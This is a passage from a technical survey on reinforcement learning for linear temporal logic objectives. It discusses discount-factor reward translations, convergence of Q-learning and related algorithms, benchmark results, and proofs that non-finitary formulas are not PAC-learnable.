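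For this reason ζ has to approach 1. Let a be a policy's satisfaction probability, and f the expected number of accepting transitions it makes before it settles in an end component. Hahn and colleagues prove that the policy's probability of reaching the sink lies between a and a + (1 − ζ)f. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between an optimal policy and the best non-optimal policy, and let f_max be the largest f of any deterministic memoryless policy. The best policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula whenever (1 − ζ)f_max < δ. So a suitable ζ below 1 always exists, but δ and f_max depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

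If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only such policies reach the sink with certainty. In practice, ζ may still need to be high. In one experiment, the agent chose between two chains of states. The first consisted of accepting transitions but led to a component without any, while the second had no accepting transitions but led to an accepting component. With a low ζ, Q-learning still rated both chains equally good after 20,000 episodes. This is unsurprising, since with ζ = ½ a run that makes 20 accepting transitions has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the sink.

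A high ζ delays the reward. The agent receives none until it reaches the sink, which takes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average, or 10,000 when ζ = 0.9999.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues pay the agent at every accepting state instead, and use a different discount factor there:

- At an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- At any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

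Each reward counts in proportion to the product of the discount factors of all the states visited before it. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability if γ and γ_B both tend to 1 and

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

γ must approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. One way to ensure this is to set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)².

To see why the condition is needed, suppose the agent visits an accepting state every m steps forever. Its value v at that state should be 1. The Bellman equation gives v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ^(m−1) v, so v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ^(m−1)). The reward makes up for the discount at the accepting state, but the other m − 1 states discount the value without adding any reward, so v is roughly 1/(1 + (m − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)). If the two discount factors are equal, v tends to 1/m, the frequency of the visits, as they approach 1. If (1 − γ)/(1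 − γ_B) tends to zero, v tends to 1 for every m.

In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which makes (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) equal to 0.001. An agent that returns every 100 steps then has a value of 0.91, compared with 0.016 if both factors were 0.99. If it returned only every 1,000 steps, its value would be about 0.50. Action B from the first example now has a higher value than action A, but it would have a lower one if its path were longer than about 10,500 steps.

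As with ζ, the best policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula once the parameter exceeds some threshold below 1. The proof requires every policy's value to be within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, where d is the smallest non-zero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. The designer cannot compute d without knowing the environment.

### Setting one discount factor to exactly 1

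If the agent discounts only at accepting states, delay does not reduce the return. Hahn's group proposed such a scheme in 2020, with γ = 1 wherever the reward is zero, and *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* adopted the same idea in 2023. In the 2023 version, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each accepting state, and each visit multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Action A is then worth 0.9/(1 − γ_B) and action B is worth 1/(1 − γ_B), so B has the higher value for every γ_B below 1.

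A run with n accepting visits earns 1 + γ_B + … + γ_B^(n−1) = (1 − γ_Bⁿ)/(1 − γ_B). This equals the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ_B, apart from the constant factor 1/(1 − γ_B). The two schemes therefore rank policies the same way, but this one rewards the agent at every accepting visit.

The paper also bounds the error for any given γ_B. The policy that maximizes the reward satisfies the formula with a probability at most 2M log(1/γ_B) below the optimum. Here M is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on runs that violate the formula. If M is 100, which is about right for the robot that always dashes, γ_B must be at least about 0.99995 to keep this bound below 0.01.

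This is more informative than a theorem about the limit alone, but M again depends on the unknown transition probabilities. If there are infinitely many policies, M can be infinite. Some policies then visit accepting states arbitrarily many times before they fail, and the paper describes them as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". M is finite when the state and action spaces are finite, because only the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies need to be considered. The paper adds that finite computer precision also makes the number of policies finite in continuous environments, but the designer still cannot tell from this how large M is.

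Setting γ to 1 also causes a problem for the learning algorithm, because the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example. In the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. Under the two-discount scheme, the equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so V = 1. For the non-accepting state, the equation is V = V, which is true of any number. The correct value is 0, but 2 also solves the equation and would make the agent choose the wrong action.

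With γ below 1, the equation for the non-accepting state would be V = γV, whose only solution is 0. Each update would shrink any error a little, whereas with γ = 1 the error never shrinks. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1, Q-learning cannot lower any of them. The charging robot's four "failed" states would then keep the value 1, and falling into the pit would be valued as highly as charging.

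Xuan and colleagues prove when the correct values are the only solution to the equation for a fixed policy. If γ < 1, they always are. If γ = 1, uniqueness requires an added condition that the solution equal 0 in every rejecting component, which is a set of non-accepting states that the agent keeps revisiting and never leaves under the policy. In components with accepting states, each visit to an accepting state still shrinks errors by the factor γ_B, so the value there must be 1. The agent eventually leaves all the remaining states, and their values follow from those of the components it can end up in.

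The theorem is hard for a learner to use, because a learner that does not know the possible transitions cannot be sure which components are rejecting. It also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy. Q-learning solves a different equation, which contains a maximum over actions and can have further wrong solutions. For example, the charging robot can rest in the yard, which leaves it in the same state without any reward. With γ = 1, resting is worth exactly the current estimate for the yard. The correct value is 1, but any larger number therefore also solves the equation if the charger's value is adjusted to match.

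A γ slightly below 1 makes the solution unique again, but errors then shrink very slowly. With γ = 0.99999 and a learning rate of 0.1, an error at the non-accepting state in the three-state example takes about 690,000 updates to halve.

### Formulas for choosing the parameters

Most of this work proves that suitable parameters exist but gives no method for choosing them. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) give explicit formulas in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. Their agent receives a reward of at most U at each accepting state. The discount factor is 1 minus the reward at accepting states and γ elsewhere. If every reward equals U, this is the two-discount scheme with γ_B = 1 − U.

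The product MDP also contains a counter of visits to accepting states, up to a limit K, so the designer can reward early visits less than later ones. This helps when some accepting states are easy to find but lead to a dead end.

The formulas are U = 1/C₁ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₁N + C₂). C₁ is the expected number of accepting visits before a run ends up in a rejecting component, and C₂ is the expected number of non-accepting visits before a run reaches an accepting component. N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits once the run is in an accepting component. In one test environment, C₁ and C₂ are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

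Shao and Kwiatkowska ran each experiment 100 times and used the model checker PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies. In this environment, learning failed to converge to the optimal policy when U was 0.5 or γ was 0.9. A smaller U, such as 0.01, or a larger γ, such as 0.995, did not harm learning. On a frozen lake where the agent often slips sideways, their methods converged after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The largest gain there came from using each environment step to update the estimates for every automaton state at once. The learner can do this because it knows the automaton and can work out what the step would have led to from each state. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* uses the same technique.

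C₁, C₂ and N depend on the transition probabilities. If the designer knows the number of states |S| and the minimum transition probability p_min, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest using |S|/p_min as an upper bound on C₁ and C₂, and |S| as an upper bound on N. These bounds do not hold in general. Suppose an agent has to succeed at ten steps in a row, each with probability ½, and returns to the start whenever it fails. There are 11 states including the goal, so |S|/p_min is 22, but the agent needs 2,046 steps on average to reach the goal.

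The formulas also leave out the gap δ between the best policy and the next best. Suppose the robot at the charger can either keep dashing back and forth or make a single attempt to reach a permanent charger, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends in the pit. Dashing gives C₁ = 100, so U = 0.01 and γ is about 0.99. Dashing is then worth about 0.34 and the single attempt about 0.31, so the robot chooses the policy that is certain to fail. The theorem still holds, so suitable values of U and γ exist, but the designer would also need to know δ to find them.

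### Why no discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues proved that a designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot always choose a suitable discounted reward. They considered the formula F *goal* in an environment like the four-state example from the first section, where the agent can gamble or go to the waiting room. The designer knows the states, actions and labels and may choose any reward function and any discount factor below 1. For every such choice, some transition probabilities make the best policy for the reward differ from the best policy for the formula. This is true even if the reward depends on the entire history, so a reward machine does not help.

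The proof compares two versions of the environment. In one, the gamble always succeeds and the agent can never leave the waiting room. A correct reward must then give gambling a higher return than waiting by some margin η. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t together add at most η/2 to the return.

In the other version, the gamble fails with a tiny probability. The agent can now leave the waiting room for the goal, but the exit probability is so small that it will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The returns change too little to reverse their order, so gambling still earns more, even though only waiting now satisfies the formula with probability 1.

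Even a discount factor of 0.99999 fails in a fairly ordinary case. Suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.99, the exit probability is 0.0005, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal. Gambling is then worth about 0.990 and waiting about 0.980. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety formulas.

The theorem assumes that the designer leaves the MDP unchanged, but the scheme with the sink adds a state. The two-discount scheme can also be seen as changing the MDP. Alur and colleagues show that an agent with several discount factors has the same values as an agent with only the largest one, γ_max, in an MDP with an extra sink. In that MDP, the agent moves from a state s with discount factor γ(s) to the sink with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max, and the other rewards are scaled up to compensate. A lower discount factor therefore has the same effect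 as a higher risk that the episode ends.

The theorem does not rule out such schemes, but the ones described above still have thresholds that depend on the transition probabilities. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether some other change to the MDP could avoid this. One alternative is to maximise average reward instead of discounted reward, as in the reward machines of the previous section and in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). Another is to build discounting into the logic, which changes what the formula means.

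If a learner finds only nearly optimal policies, the translation must ensure that any policy close enough to the best for the reward is also close to the best for the formula. Preserving optimal policies is not enough. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from safety formulas to discounted rewards can guarantee this if each step in the modified MDP uses at most one step of the original. A tiny change in the transition probabilities changes discounted returns only slightly, but it can reduce the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. A policy can therefore earn almost the highest possible reward and still be certain to violate the formula.

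## What does convergence in the limit of learning promise?

After the designer fixes a reward and a discount factor, an algorithm still has to find the best policy for them. The basic result is a convergence theorem for Q-learning, which later work on temporal logic tries to match.

### The Q-learning theorem

The theorem concerns a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor below 1. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, every estimate Q(s, a) converges to its correct value with probability 1 if two conditions hold:

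- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates α₁, α₂, … on successive visits satisfy Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the second condition implies the first, since finitely many learning rates cannot add up to infinity.

The rates αₙ = 1/n meet the condition, and each estimate is then the plain average of everything the agent has observed for that action. A constant rate of 0.1 does not, because its squares add up to infinity. With that rate, the estimate for the gamble in the four-state example would fluctuate around ½ forever, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Rates can also shrink too fast. With αₙ = 1/(n + 1)², the initial guess keeps half its weight however much data the agent collects. (Researchers have also checked the theorem by computer.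 *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) covers all rates that meet the condition if the samples are independent, and otherwise rates of 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between ⅔ and 1.)

The theorem is about estimates, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that it extends to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate. In a finite MDP, the greedy policy becomes exactly optimal once every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best.

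The theorem gives no time by which this happens, and the agent does not know the gap. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) similarly notes that a rule that stops when the policy is within ε of optimal cannot identify the best policy unless an oracle reveals how much worse the second-best policy is.

### The same theorem with very different speeds

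Chang and Bansal prove a version without a discount factor. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning for the formula F *goal*, with the value fixed at 1 in goal states and 0 in other terminal states. They assume the agent cannot stay forever in non-terminal states.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because the discount factor shrinks errors at every update. In Quasar, the shrinkage depends instead on the expected time to termination. If T is the longest expected time from any state under any policy, an exact update multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. In the four-state example with an exit probability of 0.01, T is 101 and the factor is about 0.99. With an exit probability of one in a million, the factor is about 0.999999. The algorithm can run without a value for T, but predicting its speed requires one.

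Quasar comes in two versions, and both converge with probability 1. One updates its estimates after every step. The other waits until the episode ends and then updates them in reverse order, so that information about the goal reaches the initial state in one pass. Chang and Bansal compared them on a benchmark called Firewire, where the goal is at least 76 steps away. After 280 million samples, the step-by-step version's estimate for the initial state still had the largest possible error, 1.0, although every episode had reached the goal. The backward version had an error of 0 within 215 samples.

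The assumption about non-terminal states is restrictive. Three of the nine benchmarks violated it, so Chang and Bansal merged the regions responsible into single states before training. A learner that does not know which transitions are possible can't reliably merge regions this way.

### Exploration can break the formula forever

An agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often also tries the dangerous ones infinitely often. Suppose the charging robot has learned the best policy but still picks a random action on one step in ten. It has three actions in the yard, so it dashes there on one step in 30 and falls into the pit on one step in 3,000. The learned policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, but the robot's actual behaviour satisfies it with probability 0, even after a billion steps of training.

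Chang and Bansal make the same point about their own algorithm: the value of its exploring behaviour stays a fixed distance below the optimum.

Reducing exploration over time makes falls rarer but does not end them, because the robot still has to dash infinitely often. Reducing it quickly also slows learning. If the robot explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to the yard and otherwise creeps, it dashes only about five times in its first million visits. By then it will probably not have seen a fall, so it will have no evidence that dashing is dangerous.

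Q-learning can learn a safe policy from unsafe behaviour because each update uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Singh and colleagues call such algorithms off-policy and note that they can, at least in principle, separate exploration from control. On-policy algorithms learn from the actions the agent takes, so they cannot separate the two.

The falls can destroy a real robot and may also stop the learning, whereas in a simulator they only waste time. In the four-state example, an agent in the dead end can never try the gamble again unless someone resets it, so without resets the theorem's first condition fails.

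### Two claims about the discount factor

Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. prove that when the parameters are close enough to 1, the best policy for their rewards is also optimal for the LTL formula, and Q-learning can find that policy. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* seems to contradict this. It states that, to its authors' knowledge, every earlier approach may fail to learn an optimal policy without prior knowledge of some unknown parameter.

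Both claims are correct. The earlier proofs show that a suitable value exists, but the designer has to run the algorithm with a specific value. Q-learning then converges to the best policy for that value, whether or not the value is above the threshold.

The 2024 paper removes the need to know the threshold by translating the formula into an average-reward problem, which has no discount factor, and solving that problem through a sequence of discounted ones.

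### Why the average reward needs a memory

As the petrol station example showed, a reward that depends only on the current transition cannot express "visit exactly once", because a single visit does not change the long-run average reward.

Such rewards can also fail when the task requires no memory. In the paper's second example, the agent only has to visit certain accepting transitions infinitely often. One action, "commit", usually leads to a loop of accepting transitions and sometimes to a dead end. The other, "stay", usually leaves the agent where it is and occasionally sends it on a short detour with an accepting transition. An agent that always chooses "stay" makes the detour infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1, whereas committing satisfies it with a probability below 1.

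The designer doesn't know the probabilities, so the reward must also suit an environment where the detour never happens and committing always works. In that environment, a step in the loop has to give a higher reward than a step of staying put. If the detour is instead possible but very rare, and committing very rarely fails, the average reward for each choice stays close to what it was, so committing still has the higher average. The agent therefore commits, which is the wrong choice.

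The paper's reward machine avoids this by recording which transitions have occurred. Once the detour has occurred, the machine treats staying and making detours as an accepting end component and gives a reward of 1 for every step there, no matter how rarely the detours happen.

The paper proves that, under this translation, a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. It also proves that for every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. The best average reward therefore equals the best satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of optimal for the reward is also within ε of optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues showed that discounted rewards cannot guarantee this in general.

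### A sequence of discounted problems

It remains to learn a policy with the best average reward. The paper does so in rounds k = 1, 2, 3, …. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards, which finishes after finitely many samples, with these settings:

- The discount factor is 1 − 1/k.
- The policy may fall short of the best discounted return by at most 1/k.
- The algorithm may fail with probability at most 1/k².

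Suppose a policy's average reward is d below the best. With a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, its discounted return is lower than the best by dk, up to a term that stays bounded as k grows. The permitted shortfall is only 1/k, so from some round on, a successful run cannot return this policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so from some round on, a successful run cannot return any of those with a suboptimal average reward.

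The numbers 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so on average the algorithm fails in fewer than two rounds over the infinite sequence. So, with probability 1, there is a round k₀ after which every policy it returns is optimal. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether algorithms can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit.

The discount factor now eventually passes every threshold, but nothing indicates when it does. In the earlier example, action A reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9, and action B always reaches it after 20 steps. If the agent receives 1 for each step at the goal, every successful run returns A from round 2 to round 180 and B from round 181 on. If B took 2,000 steps, the change would come at about round 19,000, and an observer who had seen the algorithm return A a thousand times in a row would have no reason to expect it.

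The paper presents this as a proof of what is possible and includes no implementation. Each round starts from scratch, though the paper suggests reusing data from earlier rounds.

### Guessing the unknown probability

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a sequence of discount factors gives no insight into when the optimal policy appears. Their 2026 algorithm uses no rewards and works directly on the formula F *goal*. The product MDP reduces other LTL tasks to this formula.

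The new algorithm builds on a known PAC algorithm that needs the minimum transition probability p_min. The agent does not know p_min, so the new algorithm tries ever smaller guesses. It works in stages k = 1, 2, 3, …, and in each stage it sets the guess p_k for p_min, the error tolerance ε_k, and the permitted failure probability δ_k all to 1/2^k.

Each stage begins with N_k simulated runs. The agent usually takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but takes a random action with a fixed probability μ, so exploration never stops here either. The algorithm counts how often each transition occurs and subtracts a margin c from each observed frequency, to get a probability that is unlikely to be too high. For an action the agent has tried n times,

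c = √(ln(2/δ_P) / 2n),

where δ_P is the permitted chance of error for that transition.

The algorithm then computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the best probability of reaching the goal from each state. The margins leave some probability unassigned, which the algorithm treats as failure when computing L and as success when computing U. Suppose the agent in the four-state example has gambled 10,000 times and won half the time. With δ_P = 0.001, the margin is about 0.02, so the gamble's value lies between about 0.48 and 0.52.

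If the agent can circle between two states forever, each state's upper bound is computed from the other's, so both stay at 1. The algorithm therefore merges every such group of states into one state and gives staying there a value of 0, unless the group contains the goal.

The algorithm must first decide whether a region is a trap, meaning that it has no exit. If an exit has probability at least p_k, the algorithm misses it in n attempts with probability at most (1 − p_k)ⁿ. It accepts the region as a trap once this bound is small enough. If the exit's true probability is below p_k, the bound does not hold, and the algorithm may mistake the region for a trap.

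### Why only finitely many stages fail

The convergence proof has three steps.

Once p_k is no larger than p_min, the PAC guarantee applies. If N_k is large enough, the policy of stage k is within ε_k of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. If the waiting room's exit probability is one in a million, the guarantee first applies at stage 20, since 2⁻²⁰ is slightly less than one in a million.

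The tolerance ε_k also keeps shrinking. The algorithm considers only deterministic memoryless policies. There are finitely many of these, so a positive gap ε_diff separates the best satisfaction probability from the next best. Once ε_k falls below this gap, any policy within ε_k of optimal must be exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues call the stage where both conditions hold K_opt.

The last step uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. The failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so with probability 1 every policy after some stage is optimal. A constant failure probability would not be enough, because if each stage failed independently with probability 1%, the algorithm would almost surely return a bad policy infinitely often.

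Stages after K_opt can still fail, and the last failure comes at a random time. The proof therefore establishes slightly less than the paper sometimes claims when it describes K_opt as the stage after which only optimal policies appear. The chance of any failure from stage K_opt onwards is at most 2/2^K_opt, which is about two in a million if K_opt is 20.

The paper also presents its guarantee as stronger than the 2024 paper's, which it describes as giving only policies whose values approach the optimum. However, the 2024 theorem on average rewards already gives exactly optimal policies from some round on. The new contribution is to relate the stage at which policies become optimal to properties of the environment, p_min and ε_diff.

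### How late the stage can be

Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate how small the gap can be. They assume that all transition probabilities are fractions. The probabilities for each state and action have a smallest common denominator, and D is the largest of these. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, D is at most 10.

For a fixed policy, the probabilities of reaching the goal from the different states solve a system of linear equations. After multiplication by the denominators, all its coefficients are integers. Cramer's rule then expresses each solution as a fraction whose denominator is at most (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Two different fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), so the smallest possible difference is

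(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For 5 states, 2 actions and D = 10, this is 20⁻²⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹. The tolerance 1/2^k first falls below it at stage k = 97.

Strictly, the theorem bounds the distance between the value vectors of two policies, which is the sum of their differences over all states. ε_diff compares policies from the initial state, where two policies could be equally good even if they differ elsewhere. The proof in the appendix compares the policies state by state, so it also covers the initial state, but it assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

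Stage 97 is a worst case, and most environments have much larger gaps. For the charging robot at the start, creeping succeeds with probability 0.9 and dashing with 0.8. The gap is 0.1 and p_min is 0.01, so K_opt is only 7. But calculating K_opt requires knowing the transition probabilities, and if those were known, learning would be unnecessary.

The stages also grow quickly. In the proof, N_k must be large enough for the agent to see even the least likely transition many times. The proof assumes only that a single simulation includes this transition with probability at least (μp_k/|A|)^|S|. In the small example at stage 97, this bound is 2⁻⁴⁹⁰ even with fully random exploration. At that rate, the agent would need more than 10¹⁴⁷ simulations on average to see the transition once. Every possible transition in this environment has probability at least 0.1, but the algorithm isn't given that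 minimum, so N_k must be large enough for a transition with probability 2⁻⁹⁷.

### What happened on the benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large". In their experiments they used a much smaller number, which grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. They also replaced the test for loops with a quicker heuristic and added a stopping rule. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover the program they ran.

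They tested it on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a 36-hour limit. The learned policies settled at a median of stage 2. Chang and Bansal later reran the program with five random seeds per benchmark and recorded how far the midpoint of L and U was from the true value when time ran out.

| Benchmark | Best probability | Observed for learned policy | Stage at which policy settled | Samples by then | Error of midpoint in the rerun |
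|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 | 0.007 |
| Zeroconf | 0.00002 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 | 0.065 |
| Philosophers | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 | 0.020 |
| Consensus | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 | 0.039 |
| Rabin | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 | 0.007 |
| IJ 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 | 0.11 |
| Firewire | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 | 0.12 |
| CSMA | 0.5 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 | 0.041 |
| Pacman | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 | 0.062 |

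Good policies thus appeared long before the worst-case calculation would suggest, and also long before the bounds could confirm them. In the Philosophers benchmark, a classic puzzle about sharing resources, the policy settled at stage 2, but L and U only began to converge around stage 16. In the rerun, the bounds were still open after 36 hours on seven of the nine benchmarks. (The error for CSMA looks better than it is. Its bounds start at 0 and 1, and their midpoint is already the correct value.)

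The results are limited evidence that the learned policies are exactly optimal. An observed value of 0.54, when the best possible is 0.55, could come from an optimal policy or a nearly optimal one. Zeroconf hardly tests the learner, because even the best policy almost never reaches the goal. The researchers could also tell that the policies had settled on good values because they knew the correct answers, but someone training an agent in an unknown environment would not know them.

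### Why an observer cannot tell that the stage has come

Such a person can see only the current policy, the two bounds and the history of earlier stages. They cannot tell from these whether the algorithm has reached K_opt, because that depends on p_min and ε_diff.

The bounds L and U are reliable only if p_k is no larger than p_min, so a small gap between them does not by itself prove that the policy is nearly optimal. Suppose the waiting room's exit probability is 10⁻¹² and the agent has spent a million steps there by stage 15. It has almost certainly not seen an exit, and a million steps are enough for the algorithm's test to classify the room as a trap. The algorithm then gives the room a value of 0 and recommends the gamble, and both bounds for the initial state are close to 0.5, although the best satisfaction probability is 1. The observer would see the same policy and bounds if the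 room had no exit.

A policy that stays the same for many stages may still not be the best one, because the agent may not yet have seen a rare transition that would change its choice. Better statistical methods cannot solve this problem for every environment, since no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for F *goal* without further knowledge.

A similar difficulty arises with ordinary average rewards, even in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. For such environments, Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a non-optimal policy tends to zero, but they warn that "there might be no way of knowing when this happens".

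In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and the other earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is 0, the policies tie in the long run, and the one with the better immediate reward is preferable. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is 0 rather than slightly positive, so the algorithm can recommend the right policy but can never certify that it is right. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop in finite time with a chosen level of confidence if and only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions. They add that a learner that only needs a nearly optimal policy may still be able to stop.

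## Why can no algorithm guarantee a good policy after finitely many steps in every environment?

We cannot tell when the policies learned by the algorithms in the previous section have become good. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, so no algorithm can remove this uncertainty in general. For example, F *goal* and G *up* are not finitary.

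For a formula to be PAC-learnable, a single algorithm must give a PAC guarantee in every finite environment and under every labelling of its states. The number of samples N may depend on the tolerance ε, the allowed failure probability δ, the formula and the size of the environment, but not on the transition probabilities. If the formula is not finitary, no finite N is large enough for every environment. The definition also requires N to grow only polynomially, but this result holds even without that requirement.

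Poor exploration is not the cause either, since the theorem also covers learners that can sample any action in any state.

### The twin environments

The proof starts from the formula F *h* and two environments that differ only in what their two actions do. The agent begins in state *g* and can end up in a goal *h* or a trap *q*, neither of which it can ever leave.

| | Action a₁ in g | Action a₂ in g |
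|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| Environment 2 | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

In each environment, an agent that keeps taking the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, while one that keeps taking the wrong action reaches h with probability 0. Once the agent leaves g a single time, it can tell which environment it is in. Until then, it only sees itself staying in g, which is equally likely in both environments.

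### How the bound follows

For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The agent leaves g with probability p whichever action it takes there, so it eventually leaves with probability 1. Its behaviour up to that moment has the same distribution in both environments. If its last action in g was a₁, it reaches h in environment 1 and q in environment 2, and if its last action was a₂, it reaches q in environment 1 and h in environment 2.

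The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments, so if ε is below ½, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.

Suppose that the N samples contain no exit from g. The samples then have the same distribution in both environments, so the algorithm outputs any given policy with the same probability in both. Let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be the conditional probabilities that this policy is good enough in environments 1 and 2. No policy is good enough in both, so ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, and at least one of ζ₁ and ζ₂ is at most ½. In the corresponding environment, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½ when the samples contain no exit.

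Each sample from g misses an exit with probability 1 − p, and samples from h or q reveal nothing. The chance that N samples contain no exit is therefore at least (1 − p)^N, and the algorithm's total failure probability in the worse environment is at least half of that. To keep its guarantee it needs

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ.

Multiplying by 2 and taking logarithms gives N log(1 − p) ≤ log(2δ). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

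N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the bound gives these numbers:

| p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | about 1,610 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

For small p this is roughly 1.6/p. But the environments always have three states and two actions, so an algorithm that computes N from ε, δ and the size of the environment has to use the same N for every p. If N is a million and p is 10⁻⁷, the samples will contain no exit about 90% of the time, and the algorithm will fail at least 45% of the time in one of the two environments. A larger ε doesn't help, because the bound is the same for every ε below ½.

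A simple learner attains this bound. It samples N times from g and uses any exit it sees to identify the right action. If it sees no exit, it commits to an action chosen by a fair coin toss. It fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)^N. The only difficulty is that choosing a large enough N requires knowing something about p.

### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem does not contradict the convergence results of the previous section. These two statements differ only in their order:

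- For every environment, there is a number N such that N samples are enough.
- There is a number N such that, for every environment of a given size, N samples are enough.

For F *goal*, the first statement is true, as the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues shows, but the second is false, because whatever N the algorithm chooses, p can be so small that N is not large enough.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines learnability without the polynomial requirement. The definition requires a bound on the number of samples such that, for every environment, some algorithm stays within that bound. Read literally, this would make every objective learnable, because an algorithm written for one known environment needs no samples. The proofs use the intended order of quantifiers, with one algorithm for all environments.

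One might also let the agent decide when to stop. This works in the twin environments, where the agent can sample until it sees an exit, which takes 1/p samples on average. The exit reveals the right action. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take, so the method gives no PAC guarantee, but a user might be content with it.

No such rule can work in the four-state example from the first section. Suppose the waiting room has no exit. A learner that is sure to stop eventually must then recommend the gamble with high probability. If the room instead has an exit of very small probability, the learner will almost certainly make the same observations before it stops, so it will still recommend the gamble, although waiting would reach the goal with probability 1.

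### From one formula to all the others

The twin-environment argument also covers G ¬*q* ("never reach the trap"). The agent ends up in *h* or *q* with probability 1, so it satisfies G ¬*q* exactly when it reaches *h*, and the same bound applies.

Yang and colleagues use what they call uncommittable words to cover every other non-finitary formula. Such a word is an infinite sequence of labels that eventually repeats one pattern forever. After any number of repetitions, switching to a certain other continuation would reverse whether the formula is satisfied.

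| Formula | Repeated pattern | If it repeats forever | Continuation that reverses this |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *h* | h does not hold | Violated | h holds |
| G ¬*q* | q does not hold | Satisfied | q holds |
| G F *charger* | The robot is at the charger | Satisfied | The robot never charges again |
| F G *up* | The pole is up | Satisfied | The pole stays down |

The finitary formula a ∧ X a has no uncommittable word, because nothing that happens after the second step can change its truth.

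Given an uncommittable word, the proof builds a larger pair of twins. A loop of states whose labels form the repeated pattern replaces g. At the end of each pass through the loop, one action leads to a region h with probability p, and the other leads to a region q with probability p. Otherwise the loop starts again. The second environment swaps the two actions. For G F *charger*, the robot charges at every step in the loop and in h, but never again once it enters q.

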